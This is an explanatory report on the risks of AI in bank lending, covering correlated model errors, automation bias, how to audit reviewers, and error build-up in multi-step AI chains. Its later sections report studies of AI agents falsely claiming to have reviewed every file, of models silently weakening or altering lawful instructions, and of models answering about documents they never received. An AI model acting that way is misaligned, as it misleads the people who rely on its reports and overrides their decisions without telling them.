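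In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models like these could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

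These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, but in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for loan files.

Kim and colleagues came closer to a bank's situation by simulating 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure error alone. Still, when a bank wrongly refuses someone, that person usually tries another bank, which helps much less if the second bank's model makes the same mistake.

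### A second model as a checker

Companies often have a second model check the first. Suppose each model makes an error on a share p of loan files, and their errors have a correlation of r. The chance that both are wrong about the same file is:

both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose one model checks another, and each is wrong on 10% of files. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of files. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both will be wrong on 4.5%. The checker is still useful, but it catches only about 55% of the first model's errors, while a bank that assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%.

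More accurate models would not necessarily solve this. If each model is wrong on only 1% of files and the correlation between their errors stays the same, both will be wrong on about 0.4% of files, which is 40 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

A checker that uses different information is more likely to be independent than one from a different company. If the first model leaves a second mortgage out of its summary, a checker that reads only the summary can't find it. A checker that reads the bank statements might find it, but it may misread the same unclear entry. If a search of the property register also missed the mortgage, it would probably be for a different reason.

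### Dependence on a few suppliers

Banks that use AI for different purposes can still depend on the same supplier. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper warned that reliance on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system, even if firms used the technology for different tasks. For instance, a faulty update from one provider could affect one bank's credit decisions and another's fraud checks on the same day.

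Three US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese technology, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026). The sources also said that advances in AI may require banks to pay more attention to their dependence on outside technology suppliers.

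Relying on the same supplier doesn't always lead to the same behaviour. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which language models were less prone to behaviour resembling a bank run than Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. The language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Perhaps models can share mistakes about facts and still react differently to a crisis, though a simulation is limited evidence for how banks would act.

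A bank can list its own suppliers, but only a supervisor can see how many banks depend on each one. Supervisors have missed such connections before. After LTCM nearly collapsed, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators had focused on individual firms and failed to address the links between industries.

### The case for sharing a model

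A shared model may be more accurate than the models it replaces. Suppose ten lenders replace their own models, each with a typical error of 1 percentage point, with a common model whose typical error is 0.5. Every lender's forecast becomes more accurate. If the old errors were independent, the average forecast across the ten lenders gets worse, with its typical error rising from 0.32 to 0.5. But if the old errors had a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average falls from 0.61 to 0.5. In this example, the shared model improves both the individual forecasts and the average once the old correlation exceeds about 0.17. Separate models provide less protection than they appear to if their developers use the same data and methods.

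Some customers benefit too. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that a shared hiring model can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more employers to choose from. Similarly, a borrower with a good score could choose among several banks, but one with a wrongly low score might be rejected by all of them.

Lenders that share a model could also find its errors sooner if they pooled their results. The bigger lender in the earlier example waited nineteen months for enough completed loans to detect its small error. By then, it had approved loans that would lead to 190 defaults the model hadn't predicted. Eight such lenders using the same model would together have enough completed loans after twelve months, when the figure for each would be 120. But they would have to share their loan outcomes, which competitors may be reluctant to do. Their borrowers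 would also be affected by the same economy, so the pooled results would be somewhat weaker evidence than the number of loans suggests.

Once someone finds the error, the supplier can correct it for everyone. When Equifax fixed its server, lenders stopped receiving wrong scores from it without having to repair anything themselves. But a supplier can also introduce a new error everywhere at once.

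Correcting an error can itself do harm when many firms do it at once. In August 2007, funds made their losses worse by reducing risk at the same time. If every mortgage lender suddenly learned that its default forecasts were too low, they would probably all tighten their standards. Some borrowers who would otherwise have repaid an old loan with a new one would then default.

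## Why do people come to trust a model too much?

Banks often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes, such as the credit officer who reads a risk note before approving a loan. But in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users seldom dispute results that favour them and may take good outcomes as proof that a model is safe. In the loan example, hardly any loans default in the first few months, so officers who benefit from the low default forecast also have little early evidence against it.

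Self-interest is only part of the explanation, because people with nothing to gain from a wrong answer often accept it too.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a loan officer might approve a loan because the risk note recommends it, even though the applicant's bank statements show missed payments. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. If the note leaves out a second mortgage, the officer may never look for one. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because the note contains nothing to disagree with.

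Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias as a problem of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A bank officer with forty files to read has to choose what to check most closely, and may give less attention to the output of a model that is usually right. On this account, even a conscientious officer can trust the model too much.

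Trusting a model too much can make experts far less accurate when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few hospitals or banks would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so these numbers don't carry over directly to ordinary work. But if wrong suggestions had been rarer, the radiologists might have been even less likely to notice them.

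### Why checkers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them on average, even though they knew the percentage in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking a majority vote of seven students didn't help at 10%, because they tended to err in the same direction.

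A more accurate model can make the person checking it less likely to catch its errors. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of files and an officer catches 70% of them, so 3% of files go out with errors. If a new model makes errors in only 1% of files but the officer now catches 40% of them, 0.6% of files go out with errors. That is a fivefold improvement, but it would have been tenfold if the officer had still caught 70%.

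Some of this relaxation makes sense. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated how long a sensible person should spend checking AI drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, and fixing it takes ten. An error that slips through costs 600 minutes later, so catching it saves 590. Each extra minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there. It is worth spending only while the chance of an undiscovered error is above:

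5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

If the model makes errors in 10% of drafts, the checker needs about 12 minutes to reduce the risk of a remaining error to 0.85%. If it makes errors in 1%, that takes less than a minute, and below 0.85% checking isn't worthwhile. Until the model is that accurate, improving it saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, because the checker always stops at the same remaining risk.

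The trouble starts when the checker misjudges the model's error rate. Suppose it is 10% but he believes it is 1%. He stops after less than a minute, and about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. He appears to save 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors later take up so much time that he causes an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. Underestimating the model by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. Few people do this calculation, and real errors vary in how hard they are to find, but a checker who is unsure is clearly better off checking too much than too little.

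Earlier field experiments fit this pattern, with some complications. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI recommendations of differing quality. According to Harvard D3, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. The study became well known as a warning that good AI makes people careless. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) asked whether it might be better for the human to stay inattentive. That depends on whether the recruiter has useful information that the model lacks.

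*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which some of 758 consultants were given GPT-4. One task included misleading data and a tricky statistical issue. Consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI but only 60% to 70% of the time with it, the co-author Ethan Mollick wrote in Big Think. Over-trust could explain the drop. But as Lijo pointed out, people with little at stake would also be right to check very little, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

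### Professionals given wrong advice

More recent trials have tested professionals, mostly doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

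The training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. However, no group in the trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Good advice can help a lot. In another Pakistani trial, physicians using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the university where the lead researcher works.

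In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and harm of a language model's advice separately. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them the model's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Physicians who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases.

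Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so those wrong answers may have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the result is worrying for a bank that tells its officers to check an AI summary by clicking on its references.

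Asking a model to defend its answer may not correct misplaced trust. In a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, described by MIT Sloan, GPT-4 responded with more persuasion when its output was questioned. Deadlines can also make bad advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

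A study of programmers may be the closest match to the credit officer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it.

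A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the work is right. Time spent on a file may be more informative, although part of the difference here is time spent repairing the code.

### Trust without feedback

People may not need a run of good results to trust an AI model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which participants discussed hard reasoning questions with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

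Participants needed evidence from outside the conversation to tell the helpful model from the unhelpful one. Those who learned the correct answer after each question went on to accept the helpful model's advice 67% of the time and the unhelpful model's 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, respectively. The participants were not professionals, and the questions were hard enough that students did slightly worse than chance on them in a preliminary test. A loan officer has more knowledge to draw on, but gets feedback at least a year late, if at all.

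Even a visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11, but that is a very small sample. Feedback on their own work may have helped more. After the programmers saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of that.

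### Loss of skill

Someone who wants to check a model may gradually lose the ability to do so. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

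The fall in adenoma detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused it. The study did not assign patients at random, and doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the rest. A heavier workload could also have lowered the rate, and there was no comparison group of centres without AI. Even if AI was the cause, the results don't show whether doctors lost skill or only concentrated less because they were used to a machine pointing things out. The difference matters because concentration might return within days, while a skill could take much longer to rebuild.

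Catching errors seems to depend on skill. In the programming study, six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. If a bank's new officers read only AI summaries, they may become very used to the tool without ever learning to spot a second mortgage in a set of bank statements.

### People who reject good advice

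People also trust good models too little. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The Federal Reserve and OCC raised a similar concern in 2011, warning that too many cautious adjustments can lead users to discount a model's output.

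In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had begun using a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. But managers could overrule its ratings, and those who did so more often hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had been acting on something the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, but the result casts serious doubt on the assumption that human judgement improves on a model.

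Medicine has similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) lists two later trials in which doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Over-reliance may be milder in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes with and without a chatbot's report on the patient and detected no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments.

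The same group of people can rely on a model too much in some cases and too little in others. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians failed to adopt correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong. They gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times. Under-reliance was therefore more common, mainly because the model was usually right. A bank that responded to the evidence on automation bias by urging its officers to override the model more often could easily make its decisions worse.

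### What an override rate can show

A bank that tracks how its overrides turn out, as the 2011 guidance recommended, can learn whether they help. Suppose officers approve 50 applicants whom the model would reject, and the model gives each an 8% chance of default. If the model is right, about four will default. If only one or two do, the officers may have information that the model lacks. But even if the model is right, there is almost a one in four chance of two or fewer defaults, so the bank needs several years of such cases, or many more officers, to be sure. When officers refuse applicants whom the model would approve, the bank never learns whether they were right.

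In 2011 the supervisors took a high override rate as a warning about the model, but they didn't discuss a rate near zero. A very low rate might mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking. If reviewers override only when they find a real error, the relationship is:

override rate = share of files with errors × share of errors the reviewer catches

The bank knows only the override rate, so it can't work out the other two. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 files a month and override the model eight times.

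| | Good model, careful team | Poor model, careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Files with errors | 10 | 80 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides | 8 | 8 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 72 |

A manager who sees only the override rate would think the teams were equally good. The amount of editing would have been a similarly misleading measure of quality in a trial of AI-written summaries for 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, yet senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the AI ones.

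### Planted errors and blind re-performance

A bank can plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch. Staff outside the team take files with known answers, insert errors such as a missing debt or a wrong income, and mix the files into the normal queue. With 20 planted errors, the careful team in the table would catch about 16 and the careless one about two. These numbers could vary by a few through chance, but the two teams would very rarely look alike. The bank can then divide the override rate by the share caught to estimate how often the model is wrong. For the careless team, 0.8% divided by 10% gives 8%.

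The planted errors have to be about as hard to find as real ones. In the programming study, the share of participants who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a bank that planted only easy errors would overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. The bank should plant omissions as well as wrong figures, since reviewers who are good at spotting one may be poor at spotting the other.

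Planting errors also changes how people work. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned after each of these whether they had been right. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, where the share stayed at 20%, but raised more false alarms. A bank could therefore use planted errors with prompt feedback to keep reviewers alert and to replace some of the feedback that comes too late from loan outcomes. But reviewers who see many planted errors may catch more than they would in a normal month, so a bank that wants to measure how many errors they normally catch should plant only a few and spread the test over a longer period.

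Blind re-performance measures how many errors get past review. A second person redoes a sample of finished files from the original documents, without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision, and the bank compares the results. In 100 files from the careful team, the second person would probably find no errors, while 100 from the careless team would contain about seven. Unlike a planted-error test, this method can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The second person can also be wrong, so someone has to settle the disagreements.

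Re-performance takes a lot of staff time, especially when errors are rare. As a rule of thumb, a bank that finds no errors in a sample can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below three divided by the number of files. To show that the rate is below 1%, the bank needs about 300 clean files. If each takes 90 minutes to redo, that is 450 hours. Planting errors takes much less time, so a bank could do it regularly and save re-performance for important decisions or for teams with unusually low override rates.

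Someone outside the team has to keep a list of the files with planted errors and remove them before the bank lends money based on a false figure. If a team fails the test, the bank needs to retrain it and recheck the files it has approved since it last passed, because a team that caught two of 20 planted errors has probably been missing real ones for some time.

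## How do errors build up when generative AI works in a chain of steps?

Redoing finished files shows how many errors a reviewer misses, but not where those errors began. An early mistake in a decision chain may pass through several later steps before anyone sees it, and each of those steps can add more mistakes.

Suppose a bank uses AI for five steps in a row: extracting figures from an applicant's bank statements, summarising them, writing a risk note, proposing loan terms and drafting the offer. If each step is right with probability p, whatever happened in the other steps, the chance that all n steps are right is:

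chance that the whole chain is right = pⁿ

If each of five steps is right 98% of the time, all five will be right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Almost one offer in ten would contain an error, although each step looks reliable on its own.

| Each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
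| 98% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% |

For the bank to have a 95% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, each step can go wrong only about once in 390 times.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, that no later step corrects them, and that all errors are equally serious. Real chains violate all four assumptions, and some of these violations make a chain safer than the formula predicts.

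Models tend to make the same mistakes. In a chain, this slightly raises the share of files that every step gets right, because the errors concentrate in the same difficult files. If two steps are each right on 90% of files, both are right on 81% when their errors are independent, and on 84.5% when their errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured.

Correction matters much more. Suppose each step is right on 95% of the files that reach it in good order, and also repairs a share c of the files that reach it with an error. Then:

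share right after a step = 0.95 × share right before + c × share wrong before

If each step is 95% accurate and c is zero, meaning no errors are repaired, only 36% of files are right after 20 steps. If c is 20%, the share levels off at 80% however long the chain gets. Raising each step's accuracy to 98% without any repair gives only 67% after 20 steps, so a modest ability to repair errors can help more than a large gain in accuracy. But c is zero for any error that a step lacks the information to detect, such as a second mortgage missing from the summary it uses.

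The formula also counts a misspelt street name and a missing mortgage as one error each. A chain with a 60% chance of being perfect may be good enough if nearly all its errors are misspelt street names.

### Twenty edits to one document

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a test of what happens to documents over many steps of editing. Marking a long series of edits normally takes an expert, so the researchers gave each editing task a reverse. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. Laban told VentureBeat that the models did not know whether they were doing a forward or a reverse task.

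The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of a few pages, five to ten editing tasks and related files that the model doesn't need. A separate program for each field compares the meaning of the original document with that of the returned one. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

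Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips (20 interactions) each. The best three lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 averaged about 50%. They called a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content to the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models met it.

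These results allow a rough test of the formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip. At that rate, it would have kept 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, after ten, but it kept 80.9%. This tests only whether losses compound at a constant rate, because the score measures how much of a document survives, not the chance that the whole document is right.

| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 20 |
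|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |

The prediction was too pessimistic for all 19 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was within two percentage points of the actual result for the first 12 interactions, but then the decline slowed, and there was no further decline between the eighteenth and twentieth interactions.

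The design of the test is probably part of the reason. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the models had to repeat some, and repeated tasks do less damage than varied ones. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated a single task ten times and 66.9% when the tasks varied. A chain of 20 different steps might therefore follow the formula more closely than these results suggest.

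Averaging across documents also slows the decline, because undamaged documents keep the average up. If a model never damaged the easy half of the documents, and the other half lost 6.4% on each round trip, the average would be 96.8% after one round trip and 76% after ten.

A short test can therefore be a poor guide to how a model performs over a long chain. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for a few models, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7% and was still declining.

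### A few large failures

Documents usually deteriorated in sudden large drops, although the averages make it look as if they got slightly worse with every edit. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever one round trip lowered the score by at least ten points, and these failures caused more than 80% of the total damage for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 interactions without a critical failure in 62% of its runs. In the other 38%, critical failures lowered the score by about 50 points per run on average.

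The formula applies more directly to critical failures, because each one either happens or doesn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. If that rate had stayed constant, 49% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but 38% did. The formula again overstates the problem, though it gives a fair idea of the scale.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also recovered about three of the points it lost per run, since its losses totaled 22.2 points but its final score was only 19.1 points below perfect.

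For a bank, this pattern is harder to manage than slow decay. When most summaries are excellent and a few are badly wrong, a reviewer who checks a small sample will probably see only excellent ones, whereas they would soon notice if each summary were slightly worse than the last. VentureBeat concluded that people should review the work as it proceeds, because one check at the end is not enough.

The stronger models' errors were also harder to spot. In the weakest models, 70% to 73% of the damage came from deleting content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter. In the two Claude models, deletions accounted for 22% to 27% of the damage, and most of the damage was content that was still there but wrong. A summary that turns the second mortgage into a car loan will look more complete than one that omits the mortgage, so a credit officer is probably less likely to question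 it.

### How far the results carry over

DELEGATE-52 is in some ways easier than office work. GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents about 1,000 tokens long but only 59.9% of 10,000-token documents, and many loan files are longer than that. Removing the unneeded files raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%, and a real office has many more such files. The models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six. A partly completed step is usually easier to reverse, so this may have raised their scores.

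In other ways the test is harsh. Nobody checked the work between steps, and the models could not ask questions. In a follow-up that May, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft Research described the benchmark as a stress test and pointed out that commercial systems can reduce such damage by checking their work and using specialised tools. Microsoft has an interest in making this point because it sells AI for office work, but the point is reasonable. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for running code and handling files, the models lost about six more points on average. Laban told VentureBeat that the tools were too general. When a model could not write a program to make an edit, it rewrote the whole file, which gave it more chances to make errors. A tool built only to move entries within a ledger might do better.

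A more serious limit for banking is that the benchmark requires every task to be reversible. Nobody can restore a set of bank statements from a one-page summary, so the benchmark leaves out ordinary summarising, the step in a loan chain most likely to lose information. It measures how well models preserve what they are meant to keep, whereas a good summary depends on choosing what to leave out.

The 19 models are also no longer the best available. Laban noted that the GPT family had risen from below 20% to around 70% in 18 months and expected models to reach near-perfect scores soon. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no public DELEGATE-52 scores yet. Some office documents are still difficult for them. One test of professional spreadsheets is listed alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for tax work. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% on the spreadsheet test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored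 30.3%. The test measures whether models get correct answers from complicated workbooks, so the scores don't show how much of a document these models would damage.

### Incomplete work that looks complete

An error in one step does more harm if nothing alerts the next step to it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and compared their final reports with the record of which files they had opened. They tested 12 models, most of them in the makers' own software. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though it could have processed them all at once.

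Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended with a misleading report. In 52.8%, the report falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in most of the rest it didn't mention the gap. The standard for opening a file was generous, since an agent only had to see one line found nowhere else. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

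If an agent like this reviewed a loan application, it might open nine of the 12 documents and report that it had reviewed the file. Neither a second model writing the risk note nor the credit officer could detect the gap from the report. The bank would have to compare the report with the log of opened files, which takes little effort but is easy to forget when the report reads well.

A model at one step can also change the task it was given. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning it in 42.8% of cases, compared with 29.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. Some of the changes may have been sensible, and a company might have accepted them if it had known. In a chain,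 however, the next step would treat the altered terms as the agreed ones.

The risk at each step depends partly on which model performs it. In tests described in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), one agent summarised stored documents for another. When both ran on equally capable models, errors occurred in none of 180 cases in one commercial product and one of 180 in another. When a weaker model wrote the summary, errors occurred in 20 and 44 cases respectively.

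Companies have a good reason to mix models, because small ones are cheap. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6.1 Sol passed much of its coding work to a small model, which cut the cost to 34% of the original. This can work well for code, which the stronger model can test. It is riskier to have a cheap model read the bank statements and save the best model for the final recommendation, because the weakest step would come first and later steps would lack the information to correct its errors.

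### Silent failures in one running system

Benchmarks can't measure how long errors last in daily use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

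In one incident, an invalid character cut short a request to a language model, which produced an error message. A badly placed logging command saved the message where the system kept its research notes. Another model, used to find themes in those notes, processed several error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models). The system sent this analysis to the owner in the normal digest.

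Ordinary software often stops or prints an error code when its input is missing, but a language model can turn that error code into a readable paragraph. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". In a bank, a model could report a failed search of the property register as a problem with the applicant's property, and a credit officer might refuse the loan because of it.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. Almost all of the system's 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks passed throughout, but 67 of the checks could not have failed because they had contained no working code for months. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them. In 13 of the 15 cases, checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind.

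The study covers only one system. Its operator, Wu, wrote the paper and used the AI model Claude to help build the system, analyse the incidents and draft the text. Nobody independent classified the failures. The 70% figure partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, since a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent. The study also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

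Generative AI also caused fewer of these incidents than the paper's title suggests. Wu classed only four of the 22 as invented content, and in one of those an ordinary script had produced the filler. The 60-day failure happened because the computer's security settings blocked a backup. Most of the silent failures were ordinary software faults, which any company that links many automatic steps can expect, but language models added a new way for those faults to stay hidden.

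If a chain handled 1,000 loans a month and a fault in one step went unnoticed for 60 days, the fault would affect about 2,000 loan files.

### Errors that reached clients and courts

Companies seldom publish their own AI errors, so most known cases come from outsiders who checked. In the best-known case, Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The department published the report in July 2025, and an academic noticed that some of the references did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to press reports that October. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model to help produce the report. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

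The false references had presumably passed a review at Deloitte and another at the department. Each reviewer could reasonably have assumed that someone had already looked up the sources. The recommendations did not change, which could mean that the argument depended little on the references. That would be reassuring about the advice, but it would still leave doubts about how carefully anyone had read it.

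Lawyers have had similar trouble. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, puts the number of court cases with sanctions at more than 2,000, though this is a commentator's figure and best treated as rough. Hetzscholdt also describes assistants writing about documents they never received because the file upload failed without warning. In OpenAI's own tests, testers deleted images and its o3 model still answered questions about them 86.7% of the time. That model dates from 2025, and Hetzscholdt says later efforts to train models to admit such gaps have been uneven.

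These cases probably give a distorted picture of which errors are common, since invented references may be well known mainly because they are easy to expose. Anyone can look up a reference, and in court the other side has a strong reason to. An error in a summary of an applicant's bank statements is harder to find, because nobody outside the bank can check the summary and the applicant may never see it.

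### Agents that repair their own errors

Agents also correct many of their mistakes, especially in programming. In the tests reported in *Delegent*, GPT-6.1 Sol working alone took 84 turns per coding task, editing, testing and fixing in a loop. If each turn were right 99% of the time, the formula would give it a 43% chance of making no mistakes. That is a poor estimate of the chance that the finished code works, because the agent spends many of those turns finding and fixing earlier mistakes.

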